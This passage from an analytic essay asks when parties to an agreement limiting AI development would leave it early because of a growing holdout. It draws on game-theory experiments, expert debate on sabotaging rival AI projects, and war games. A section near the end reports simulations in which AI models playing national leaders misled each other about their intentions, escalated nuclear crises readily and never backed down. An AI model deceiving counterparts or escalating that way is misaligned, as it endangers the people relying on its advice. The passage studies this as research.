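Neither group behaved quite as the model predicts. When the game would probably continue, declining players still accepted more than a third of the generous offers, although the model predicts they would reject them all. When the game would probably end soon, the model predicts no fighting, but players rejected about half of all offers. Much of this happened because rising players offered too little, averaging 0.63 the second time through, well below the 0.73 that should have secured peace.

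The result runs against the usual advice on cooperation, which is to make sure the parties expect to keep dealing with each other. A long future helps two signatories who can punish each other for cheating, but it also gives a growing holdout more time to exploit them.

### Binding promises and empty ones

No promise about the future was binding in Tingley's game, but Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, had each participant play both with and without binding promises. Two players, whom the instructions describe as national leaders, bargain over a prize worth 10 points. In the first stage they are equally strong, and a war would give each of them 5 points minus a cost of 2. In the second stage, a war would give the rising player 7 points and the declining player 3, again minus 2 each. The rising player demands a share in the first stage, but neither player receives anything until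 the second. When promises are binding, the computer holds the rising player to that demand; otherwise, the rising player can ask for more after growing stronger.

Without enforcement, a declining player who waits can count on only 1 point, so they should fight at once for 3. With enforcement, the two players can agree on any split that leaves the declining player at least 3. As the theory predicts, conflict was much more common without enforcement.

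Some pairs also didn't know each other's cost of war. Quek found that this made no significant difference to how often they fought. This fits the model, which predicts war without enforcement whether or not the players know each other's costs. The result doesn't show that secrecy would be harmless in an enforceable agreement.

Quek's design makes the commitment problem as severe as possible, because the rising player can't hand over anything in advance. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) allowed an advance payment. They ran seven versions of their game with 470 students in Nanjing, who played 20 rounds each. In every round, two players divide 10 tokens in a first stage and another 10 in a second. The rising player makes both offers. Only the declining player can start a war, so neither player has to fear a surprise attack. A war in either stage is fought over all 20 tokens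 and costs each player 5.

In the baseline version, the declining player would win a war 80% of the time in the first stage and 30% in the second. Fighting at once is therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens on average. The rising player can hand over at most 10 in the first stage and cannot make a binding promise about the second, so the model predicts war every time. Each of the other versions changes one feature.

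| Version | Prediction | Declining players who fought in the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | War | 56.6% |
| Declining player's first-stage chance of winning is 70% | Peace | 41.0% |
| Second-stage offer is binding | Peace | 44.3% |
| War costs 9 tokens | Peace | 26.8% |
| War costs 1 token | War | 71.8% |
| Players can chat for two minutes first | War | 28.9% |
| Players keep the same partner and role | War | 37.4% |

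The three changes that should bring peace according to the model reduced fighting, but it remained common over the 20 rounds as a whole. Chatting and keeping the same partner each reduced fighting by more than a binding offer did, although neither should matter in the model.

The chat seems to have worked by helping players agree on an equal split of the 20 tokens. Some pairs settled on 10 tokens in the first stage and none in the second, and others settled on 5 in each. A declining player who accepts 5 has to trust the other player to give the remaining 5 later. Declining players rejected a first offer of 5 tokens 31% of the time with chat, compared with 66% in the baseline version.

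Without chat, such trust would have been misplaced, because rising players in the baseline version gave away an average of only 0.47 tokens out of 10 in the second stage. They could announce their second-stage plans in advance, but these announcements were unenforceable and had no measurable effect on whether the declining player fought.

One reason so many declining players chose peace in the baseline version may be that they had little to gain by fighting. War was worth, on average, only one token (about three US cents) more than the best first offer. It was also a gamble, with an 80% chance of gaining 15 tokens and a 20% chance of losing 5, so a cautious player might prefer a certain 10. When the cost of war fell to 1 token, fighting at once was worth 15 tokens on average, and 65% of declining players fought even after an offer of all 10 tokens, compared with 47% in the baseline version.

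The unexpected wars have two main explanations. Rising players often offered too little. Even when they could make a binding promise, they offered less than the necessary 11 tokens in 42% of cases. Declining players also seem to have cared about fairness. When war cost 9 tokens, a first offer of 7 should have been enough, but many fought unless they got all 10. Rising players learned to offer all 10, and war almost disappeared in the later rounds.

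Binding promises helped the rising player less than the theory predicts. In equilibrium, being able to make a binding promise should raise the rising player's payoff from −1 token to 9. In the experiment, the rising player's payoff was about 3.6 with or without binding promises, while the declining player's rose from 10.2 to 11.8 when they were available. A holdout that expected a similar result would have little reason to accept binding limits, even if the limits made conflict less likely.

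In all of these games, the experimenter fixes the shift in power. In *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2021), players cause it themselves by buying weapons while they earn money over many rounds. The player with more weapons can pay to strike, which wipes out most of the victim's future earnings and any chance of striking back. A balance of power helped keep the peace. Deterrence also worked better when players couldn't see each other's weapons, perhaps because nobody could be sure of being ahead. If the same is true of AI, monitoring that reveals exactly who is ahead could make an attack more tempting, while also making cheating easier to catch.

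### Fear of being second

A party may also leave an agreement because it thinks its partner is about to leave. *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) isolates this fear in a game with no shift in power. Two strangers start with 1,500 yen each, and either can press a button within 60 seconds. If neither does, both keep their money. The first to press pays 100 yen, and the other loses 1,000 yen and can no longer strike back.

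Greed can't explain an attack in this game, because even a successful attacker ends up with 1,400 yen instead of 1,500. The two remaining motives are fear that the other player will attack and spite (a wish to leave the other player worse off). To separate them, Simunovic and colleagues ran a version in which only one of the two players could attack. Almost half of the players attacked when both could, but only one in 26 did when the other player couldn't.

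Simunovic, in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis on the same research, describes waiting as clearly the better choice. That is true only for players who expect the other to wait. Let r be the chance that the other player attacks, and suppose that when both try, each is equally likely to be first. Waiting then costs a player 1,000r yen on average, and attacking costs

100(1 − r) + 550r = 100 + 450r.

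Attacking is the better choice if r is above about 18%. Almost half of the players attacked, so anyone who correctly guessed what the others would do was better off attacking, even though everyone would have been better off if nobody had attacked.

*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) describes a repeat of the game with 176 Japanese students, in which each player started with 1,000 yen and a victim lost only 500. By the same calculation, attacking is worthwhile only if r is above 33%. Just 19% of the students attacked, so this time waiting was the better choice. If signatories think the same way, reducing the losses from leaving last should make them less eager to leave first.

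Fear may not be as dominant as the first study suggested. *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior* reports a later version of the game in which 57% of players attacked when both could, but so did 32% of those whose partner could not attack. The same condition produced attack rates of 4% in one study and 32% in another, so any single rate should be treated with caution.

The later study also gave players a purely defensive button. When both players could act, only 13% still attacked, and 46% defended themselves instead. *War or Peace?* found a similar result among American, Chinese and Japanese participants, most of whom switched from attack to defense when they could. A party restrained by an agreement may likewise feel less need to leave if it has permitted ways to protect itself, as the United States had under the INF Treaty.

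### When cooperation starts to break down

Many people cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas with a known end, despite the logic of backward induction, but experiments long gave conflicting results on whether they learn to cheat with practice. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalyzed the earlier experiments and ran a new one, in which people played games of four or eight rounds many times with different partners.

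They found that whether cooperation gets started depends heavily on the payoffs and the number of rounds, although backward induction implies that neither should matter. The earlier ten-year example shows why they might. In that example, each player gets 3 if both comply and 1 if both cheat; if only one cheats, the cheater gets 4 and the other gets 0. Suppose each player will either cheat throughout or comply until the other cheats. In a two-round game, complying is the better bet only if there is more than a 50% chance that the other player will try it too. The threshold falls to 17% in a four-round game and 6% in a ten-round game, because a player in a longer game risks less by trying to cooperate, relative to what cooperation could bring.

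With practice, players came to cooperate as long as their partner did, up to some round near the end, and then defected. In pairs that had begun to cooperate, the first defection came earlier as the players gained experience. Embrey and colleagues found the unraveling that backward induction predicts, but it was gradual and far from complete.

For signatories facing a holdout, the last chance to exit safely could act like the final round in these experiments. If so, the experiments suggest that the first signatory would leave somewhat before that point, but probably not on the day the agreement starts.

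Governments can't repeat the same agreement dozens of times, so they may never learn to leave earlier through repetition, but their analysts can work out the logic in advance. Tingley ran the bargaining game with students on a game theory course, some before and some after a lecture on repeated games. Those who had heard the lecture were about 9% more likely to reject a first offer, although the margin of error included no effect. They also made higher offers when they were the rising player.

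### What happens when players can respond at once

The timing models imply that a shorter response lag makes cheating less attractive. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, tested this with prisoner's dilemmas that lasted 60 seconds. In the continuous version, players earned money every moment and could switch between cooperating and defecting at any time. Median mutual cooperation was about 90% in most cases. When players could change their choice only at the start of each of eight periods, cooperation was less than half as common. When they could choose only once for the whole game, it was close to zero.

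Friedman and Oprea then varied the number of periods. Cooperation rose almost linearly as the periods got shorter, and with one-second periods it came close to the level seen in continuous time. In *Time Flies*, Cheikbossian, Meloso and Sekeris see this as a hint that cooperation in games with a known end may depend on how quickly people can act, in which case it would not require altruism or a taste for revenge.

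The payoffs from the ten-year example also show why response speed matters so much. Suppose the players earn those amounts every second, so a full minute of cooperation is worth 180. A player who cheats gains 1 per second until the other responds, then loses 2 per second until the end. If the response takes 7.5 seconds, as it can with eight periods, cheating is profitable only in roughly the last 11 seconds and gains at most 7.5. If the response takes one second, cheating is profitable only in the last 1.5 seconds and gains at most 1. Each player still has a reason to cheat just before the other does, but would gain very little.

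A fast response also makes it easier to start cooperating, or to resume after a breach, because a player can try cooperating for a moment and stop if the other doesn't follow, losing almost nothing. Friedman and Oprea conclude that the ability to respond quickly makes cooperation more stable and defection less so.

If it takes a year to notice a breach and respond, an eight-year agreement roughly resembles the game with eight periods. To resemble the game with one-second periods, the lag would have to be about seven weeks. Training an AI system to catch up could easily take longer than that, even if inspectors noticed the breach at once. Players in the experiment also saw every defection immediately, and a defection never left a player weaker for the rest of the game.

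The original preemptive strike game also lasted 60 seconds, and its players could react just as quickly, yet almost half of them attacked, nearly always within the first second. Speed didn't protect them because a successful attack left the victim unable to respond. A short response lag may therefore keep signatories in an agreement if a rival's lead would grow gradually, but it would help much less if the first to break out could disable everyone else.

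### From students to governments

The sums in these experiments are tiny compared with what governments have at stake. In the supplement to *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek argues that this may lead experiments to understate the commitment problem, because people are probably less trusting when a broken promise could lead to deaths. But higher stakes also make fighting more frightening. In Nanjing, raising the cost of war from 5 tokens to 9 cut the share of declining players who fought by more than half. So the effect of higher stakes depends on whether they add more to the losses from fighting or from being exploited.

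Leaving an agreement usually harms a state much less than fighting a war, so the closest version of the game in that respect is the one in which fighting cost only 1 token. In that version, 72% of declining players fought. But fighting gave them a good chance of winning everything, while leaving an agreement gives a state only a chance to compete.

Leaders also differ from students. Tingley notes that the students were mostly liberal and mentions evidence that conservatives are more willing to support preventive action. This difference could easily change how often people fight, but Tingley sees no clear reason why it would reverse the effect of a longer future. The experiments are therefore better evidence about what makes conflict more or less likely than about how likely it is.

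Groups may behave differently from individuals too. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) had individuals and three-person groups play the preemptive strike game against each other. The attack rate was highest when a group faced a single person, although the researchers had expected people to attack most when facing a group. A group facing one person is the closest any of these experiments comes to several signatories facing one holdout, but the group had no agreement to keep and its opponent wasn't growing stronger.

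None of these experiments has a growing outsider facing a group bound by an agreement. Testing that would take at least two players who do better if both hold back and a third who gains strength while they do. The first two would also need the option to stop holding back without ending the game. In the experiments on shifting power, the declining player can only accept an offer or start a fight that settles the rest of the game, so these experiments can't show whether people would leave an agreement just to start catching up with a rival.

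Dong and Huang's *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War*, published in March 2026, describes a planned experiment in which the declining player can also use sanctions to slow the rising player's growth. Closer economic ties make both players richer but speed up that growth. Dong and Huang expect moderate ties to lead to war, because power would shift quickly and sanctions would be weak. They expect very close ties to keep the peace, because the threat of severe sanctions would restrain the rising player. The game still has only two players, and neither has promised a third party to hold back.

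## Expert assessments and war games about advanced AI

How long a restrained party can safely wait depends on how fast the holdout pulls ahead and how much power its lead brings. No historical case can establish either for advanced AI, so governments would have to rely on measurements of current systems, expert judgment and exercises. Most of the experts ask when a state would attack a rival rather than when it would leave an agreement, and some of their reasons for expecting peace don't apply to a state deciding whether to leave.

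### How large is the lead?

The gap between the United States and China gives some idea of how far apart two AI powers can get. The strongest released models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best downloadable models are Chinese and are some months behind. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so comparing public models gives only a rough estimate of the gap.

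The gap in computing power looks much larger. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

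That is a 14-fold difference. If capacity doubled every six months, the rate Gan assumes for total computing power, Horinger would take almost two years to reach Colossus 2's current size. One pair of sites can't represent two countries, and a developer can spread its work over several data centers. Still, China's models are much closer to the frontier than its largest data centers are, so a holdout's chips alone would be a poor measure of its lead.

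The best AI models are improving fast. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. According to ARC Prize, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

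These scores measure the pace of progress, not one country's lead over another. But when progress is this fast, the gap in what two countries' systems can do may grow enormously even if the lag in months stays the same. A country exactly eight months behind the frontier would still have been scoring under 1% in November, when the leader had reached 79%. GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores also show how much a result can depend on the setup.

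### From better models to greater power

A lead in AI models may not last, because rivals can steal the models. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage cites RAND's finding that the leading AI companies are years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state hackers. Brundage expects other states to stay close behind the United States by default, limited mainly by how much computing power they have for adapting and running what they steal. In another chapter, Karl Mueller suggests that China might even be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then steal the results and try to make better use of them.

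In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney raises a problem with this plan: China has fewer chips, so it might not be able to compete even with the same models. A country with 14 times the computing power of another could run 14 times as many copies of the same system.

A signatory that could copy the holdout's best model soon after leaving the agreement would have a short response lag, so it could stay in longer at less risk. This option would help little if the holdout tightened its security or if the signatory had let its stock of chips run down while it complied.

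Turning a lead in models into a lead in power also takes time. Fearon's chapter in the same collection gives the example of an AGI that works out how to make swarms of drones fight extremely well. Someone still has to build the factories, and a military whose parts want different things has to make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones. Fearon suspects that the biggest military gains will go to the country that best reorganizes its defense industry around AGI, a task that depends more on its government and society than on its AI. Mueller assumes that major economies and militaries would need more than a few years to adopt AGI widely.

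RAND researcher Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that progress will probably be uneven. AI may transform some fields while others, such as biology, remain too complex for intelligence alone to bring quick results, so no country would gain an advantage in everything at once. Mazarr also expects superintelligence to emerge from many small steps. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores suggests that such steps can happen very quickly, though it is not evidence of how fast armies and factories will change.

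Rendall and colleagues take the possibility of faster change more seriously. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster in the five years after AI outperforms people at most tasks.

Slow adoption may not give signatories more time, because it also slows their own recovery. In the earlier example, the holdout gained 8 months of lead a year, the signatory took 12 months to respond, and the last safe exit came at 6 months. Suppose slow adoption halves the holdout's gain to 4 months a year but adds 6 months to the signatory's response time. The last safe exit moves to 18 months. If slow adoption instead added 18 months to the response time, the last safe exit would stay at 6 months.

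### Would states sabotage a rival's AI?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state facing a rival close to superintelligence would sabotage the rival's AI projects rather than wait or simply race. A superintelligence would endanger everyone if the rival lost control of it, and could let the rival dominate everyone else if it did not. Other states would fear for their survival in both cases, and the paper predicts, in a passage that Mazarr quotes, that they "will act to disable threatening AI projects". They might start by secretly corrupting training runs and go as far as physically destroying data centers.

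Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. No country would dare to bid for dominance, because its rivals would wreck the attempt. Delaney points out that they are making two claims. The first is a prediction that states will behave this way by default. Someone could accept it and still reject the second, which is that governments should try to make the standoff more stable because it is the safest path available.

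Mazarr rejects both. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't believable. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A country might also hope to reach superintelligence before anyone struck, and then use it to block the attack.

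Mazarr also objects to the Cold War comparison. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other by striking first. A standoff over AI sabotage would instead require both sides to always be ready to strike first. Each would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and a misreading could start a war.

The two sides disagree partly about how easy it is to sabotage AI development. Delaney considers computing power very centralized now and relatively easy to sabotage, although developers could move it underground or spread training over many sites. Mueller thinks the size and diversity of the American AI industry already make it difficult to attack effectively. Both could be right, since a hacker might delay one training run without coming close to stopping the industry. Root's single-round game, in which both countries sabotage each other,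 doesn't settle the question, because it assumes sabotage is available and worthwhile.

If sabotage worked, it could replace leaving an agreement. A signatory that could reliably set back the holdout's program could keep to the limits and still benefit from its partners' restraint. It would also have a reason not to leave, because it would become a target if it started racing. If Mazarr is right that threats of sabotage aren't believable, neither effect would help, and a signatory afraid of the holdout would have to choose between waiting and leaving.

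### Fearon on AGI and nuclear deterrence

Fearon doubts that AGI would shift power between nuclear states enough to cause a preventive war. In the chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Even massive economic growth from AGI would therefore not let a country safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

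AGI could change this only by enabling a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons, or a nearly perfect defense against them. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of pieces of hardware and software would have to work on the first attempt, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success.

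The target would also respond. It could build decoys, disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and choose its plans by flipping coins in private, which no amount of intelligence could predict. If missile defenses became nearly perfect, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country in advance. Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, partly out of worry about American missile defenses, which can't stop it. Fearon admits that these countermeasures could themselves be dangerous and expensive.

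Fearon compares conflict between major powers before the nuclear age to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can win despite being weaker. A country fighting for its survival would usually bid higher than one trying to expand its influence.

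In terms of Fearon's original model, nuclear deterrence limits how much the declining side can lose by waiting and makes attacking extremely costly. Only the first effect applies to early exit, because leaving an agreement doesn't risk immediate nuclear retaliation. Fearon accepts that a country with better AI might seize disputed territory that its rival doesn't consider vital, and that a large one-sided lead in cyberattacks could help conventional forces considerably, at least for a time. A signatory might leave over such dangers even if its survival was never in doubt.

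The argument could still give a nuclear-armed signatory reason to wait longer. Under the earlier rule, a 1% chance that the holdout is fast could justify leaving if the loss from falling behind for good were 100 times the benefit of staying longer. If nuclear deterrence reduces that loss to three times the benefit, the signatory can wait until the chance exceeds 25%.

However, many signatories would not have nuclear weapons. A country relying on an ally's arsenal would have to trust the ally to risk its own cities, and a company would have no such protection against a competitor taking its customers. Fearon's reassurance therefore applies best to a few great powers.

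Fearon's concern is that if an analyst may imagine a superintelligence having any power at all, including control over people's minds, no policy can be judged sensible. Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon seems to discount superintelligence because nobody can say what it would be like. They point out that viruses were once hard to conceive of too, and biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. The two positions are partly compatible, since a government can't plan around unlimited powers but has little reason to be confident that it has thought of all the realistic ones.

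### What leaders believe and what they can't see

Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues explains why Fearon could be right and a war could still happen. Mueller argues that the AI race would have to give leaders a reason to use force, and deterrence would then have to fail because they decided an attack was worth its risks. Both depend on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are correct. Mueller compares Chinese leaders who expected to lose the race decisively with Japan's leaders in 1941, who attacked out of desperation.

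Mueller is fairly optimistic about the second step. Leaders usually avoid a war between great powers because the harm it would do is so clear. Small attacks are harder to deter, especially if the attacker expects nobody to trace them. A state that is losing might also accept retaliation against its own AI industry if its attack did more damage to the leader's.

A lawful withdrawal is easier still, because the other side normally has no right to answer it with force. A country could therefore leave an agreement over a mistaken belief that would not be enough to make it start a war. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its military power, but notes that its companies attract investment by doing so. A holdout's companies could unintentionally frighten signatories into leaving by promoting their products.

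Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when nobody knows how capable a rival's systems are or where the rival would draw its red lines. States that can't tell tend to assume the worst. Kreps cites the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps therefore thinks reaching AGI quickly could be safer, if rivals could follow each other's progress through published tests and signs such as the use of computing power. AGI might then help governments predict how the other side would react.

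By this reasoning, an agreement to slow AI development could make early exit more likely, since it would prolong the period in which each side has to guess. But transparency matters more than speed in Kreps's argument. A slow program that outsiders could observe would leave less room for error than a fast, secret one. Kreps also acknowledges that a country that opens up may put itself at a disadvantage if its rival doesn't. As Tan argued, clear evidence that a holdout is close to AGI could also set off the rush that better information was supposed to prevent.

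Brundage disagrees with Kreps about speed. Fast competition pushes developers to cut corners on safety, and a state that believed a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent could feel compelled to strike first. Their timelines also differ widely. Writing in 2025, Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage's timeline is closer to correct, the ambiguous period will be short whether or not anyone tries to shorten it.

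### Attacks to protect a monopoly

Burdette and Demelash tried to assess the danger of war more systematically. They developed a framework of variables that affect the pressure for preventive war, along with three scenarios of how that pressure might lead to an attack over AGI. They concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a country that already has AGI is more likely to attack to keep its monopoly than a country without it is to attack to prevent one. A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

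According to these findings, war is more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI. The newsletter Import AI pointed out that telling leaders how much AI could change the world might therefore increase the danger. Similarly, a government that has signed an agreement needs accurate warnings to decide when to leave, but vivid warnings could make it leave too soon.

Protecting a monopoly is plausibly the more likely motive. A country that already has AGI knows what it stands to lose, while a country trying to stop a rival must act on a forecast. The monopolist may also be stronger, and Levy noted that weaker states rarely start preventive wars against stronger ones.

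If so, restrained parties have to consider both whether they could catch up and whether a holdout with AGI might attack or sabotage a signatory that left the agreement and began to close the gap. This danger would bring forward the last date on which a signatory could safely leave, because it would have to recover before the holdout was strong enough to stop it. But it could also persuade a signatory that had already missed that date to stay, since leaving would provoke the holdout for little benefit.

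The low probability of war is no guide to the probability of exit, which usually costs much less.

### Delaney's chain of estimates

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives numerical estimates for the sabotage argument. Delaney assumes that the United States is the leader and that China might sabotage it, though the roles could be reversed.

| Step | Estimate | Some reasons for doubt |
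|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence | About 70% | Nuclear deterrence might survive |
| Given that fear, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% | China might fear escalation or expect to catch up |
| Given those attacks, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% | It might think China is bluffing or move its data centers underground |

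Multiplying the three figures gives about a 25% chance that all three steps happen (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252). The multiplication is valid whether or not the steps are "largely independent", as Delaney describes them, because the second and third figures are already conditional on the earlier steps.

Independence would matter if the three figures were stand-alone estimates, because 70%, 60% and 60% would then be consistent with any overall chance from zero to 60%, depending on how often the three things happened together. The steps do seem to be related. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. China would then attack mostly when it expected the Americans to back down, and if its judgment was good, they usually would. Raising the last figure to 80% for this reason would bring the total to about 34%.

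If each of the three estimates were 10 percentage points lower, the total would be 15%, and if each were 10 points higher, it would be 39%. The figures are one researcher's judgment, so they are less useful than the breakdown into three estimates, which shows where people who disagree about the total differ.

The chain can be adapted to early exit. The first step is similar, because a signatory that expects to lose nearly all its power has a strong reason to leave. Some objections to the second step would largely disappear, since leaving an agreement carries less risk of escalation than attacking data centers and breaks no long-standing norm. A signatory might still wait because it hopes to catch up by copying, or because there is no clear red line and progress in small steps may never present an obvious moment to leave. The third step drops out, since a signatory can leave whether or not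 the holdout backs down. As an illustration, if the chance of leaving, given the fear, were 80%, the chance that a signatory both has the fear and leaves would be 56%, so exit could be much more likely than successful sabotage.

### A holdout that may not be racing

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, argue that a country that starts a race to superintelligence might be overtaken, trigger a war, or help create AI that nobody can control. The first two dangers are familiar from earlier arms races. The third could be disastrous even for the country that wins.

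Rendall and colleagues have doubts about whether a state would start a preventive war over AI. Leaders have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction, which makes them less likely to attack over it. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was clearly improving itself very fast. An AI race could also make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

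The same complacency could keep signatories in an agreement for a while, because leaders who don't take superintelligence seriously have little reason to fear a holdout that is close to building it. But a dramatic breakthrough might change all their minds at once and cause them to rush to leave together.

Rendall and colleagues also question whether the race exists. They find little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people and organizations connected with the United States have almost entirely constructed the story of a race. Some of them may believe it, while technology companies have a commercial interest in exaggerating the threat. The American government has loosened some controls on chip exports to China, which is hard to reconcile with an all-out race. But public evidence can't rule out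 a secret Chinese program.

A signatory might leave an agreement because it wrongly believes that a holdout is racing. The holdout might then start racing in response, which would make the signatory's fear look justified. Rendall and colleagues warn that belief in a race could push China into one in this way. For a signatory, evidence about a holdout's intentions may therefore be as valuable as evidence about its AI capabilities.

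### Exercises with human players

War games let researchers observe how people respond to a sudden AI advance in a simulation. In RAND's Infinite Potential series, participants advise the American president during an imaginary crisis. According to Girven, who described the series for RAND, it had included 52 two-hour sessions based on nine scenarios. The sessions totaled more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per session. The players included policymakers, researchers and people from industry.

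*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learn from American intelligence agencies that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has reached what it considers AGI and asks the government for support. A facilitator playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion, and the group recommends a course of action.

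The participants' advice depended on what they believed about AGI. Those who thought the first country to get it would gain a major advantage favored a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

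Participants also struggled to judge whether the technical claims were true. They wanted the government to be able to determine quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. Without that ability, they had to base their recommendations on a foreign government's stated ambition and a company's description of its own product.

Neither country in Two Moonshots is limited by an agreement that it could leave. But the split among participants suggests that the same news could drive one signatory out of an agreement and persuade another to seek a deal with the holdout. The split also suggests that a notice period, such as the four months Finke recommends, could be useful. A government rushing to bypass its own procedures would have to spend that time checking whether the holdout's breakthrough was real, unless it was willing to cheat.

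The exercise provides limited evidence because it was run only six times, the participants risked nothing, and they saw the crisis only from the American side. The discussions are more useful for understanding why people disagree than for predicting what a government would do, and Girven describes the aim of the series as preparedness rather than prediction.

In Intelligence Rising, a game that a group of academics has been developing since 2019, players take the roles of government leaders and company executives as AI advances. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), the technology companies usually race each other, and they stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally. Governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system.

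This is the preventive attack that the theory predicts. However, "sometimes" does not specify how often it happens, and players may take risks in a game that they would avoid in office. The game's developers also found that teams often reach transformative AI at about the same time. If real races went the same way, a signatory would have less reason to fear that a holdout's early lead would become permanent.

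### Crises played by AI models

AI models can play far more games than people can, and some researchers now use them as players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of opposing countries in a nuclear crisis. The models misled each other about their intentions and reasoned about their opponents' beliefs and next moves.

The models also escalated readily. The taboo against nuclear weapons did not hold them back, although all-out strategic attacks were rare. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and conflicts sped up when each side found the other's threats credible. No model ever gave way or withdrew, even under severe pressure. At most, they reduced the level of violence.

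Payne's result on credible threats raises doubts about the plan to keep the peace through sabotage, which assumes that a believable threat makes a rival stop. If leaders reacted as Payne's models did, threatening to destroy a holdout's data centers could start the fight the threat was meant to prevent. But the models faced a nuclear crisis already under way, while a holdout might receive such a threat years before its program became dangerous, when it could still slow down without seeming to surrender.

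The refusal to withdraw in Payne's simulation does not show whether a country would leave a treaty. Withdrawal there means backing down from a confrontation, but a country that leaves a treaty may be preparing for one.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players play two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. They argue that researchers still need to find out why AI players escalate. The models might be responding to the incentives in the crisis, but they might also be repeating patterns from books and articles in their training data, or reacting to how a researcher worded the instructions. In the last two cases, we would learn almost nothing about human leaders from thousands of repeated games.

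The simulations may be more useful as evidence about AI advisers. If a signatory's government asked a model whether a holdout's growing power justified leaving the agreement, the model's tendencies could affect the decision. Researchers could test this by giving models the role of a party bound by the agreement and varying the holdout's growth, the reliability of the evidence and what the party would lose by leaving. Changing the prompt's wording while keeping the incentives the same would help show whether the advice depended on the situation or on the wording.

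## What AI companies and governments have done when rivals did not hold back

The people who run AI companies and governments have far more at stake than players in a war game, so their decisions are better evidence of how parties that have accepted limits behave. But their reasons are harder to establish, because a company that drops a limit may blame its rivals even if it would have dropped the limit anyway.

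### A test for early exit

Four questions help distinguish early exit from other reasons for dropping a limit. When did the party drop it? What reason did it give? Did the rival already have an advantage, or did the party only expect one? Would money or politics explain the decision just as well?

When a company drops a limit it had accepted, it is hard to tell whether money or rivalry was the reason, because a company that falls behind its rivals loses customers. One test is whether it would have kept the limit if every rival had accepted the same one. If so, pressure from rivals led it to drop the limit, even if it feared only lost revenue. Rivals had little influence if the company simply wanted income that the limit ruled out.

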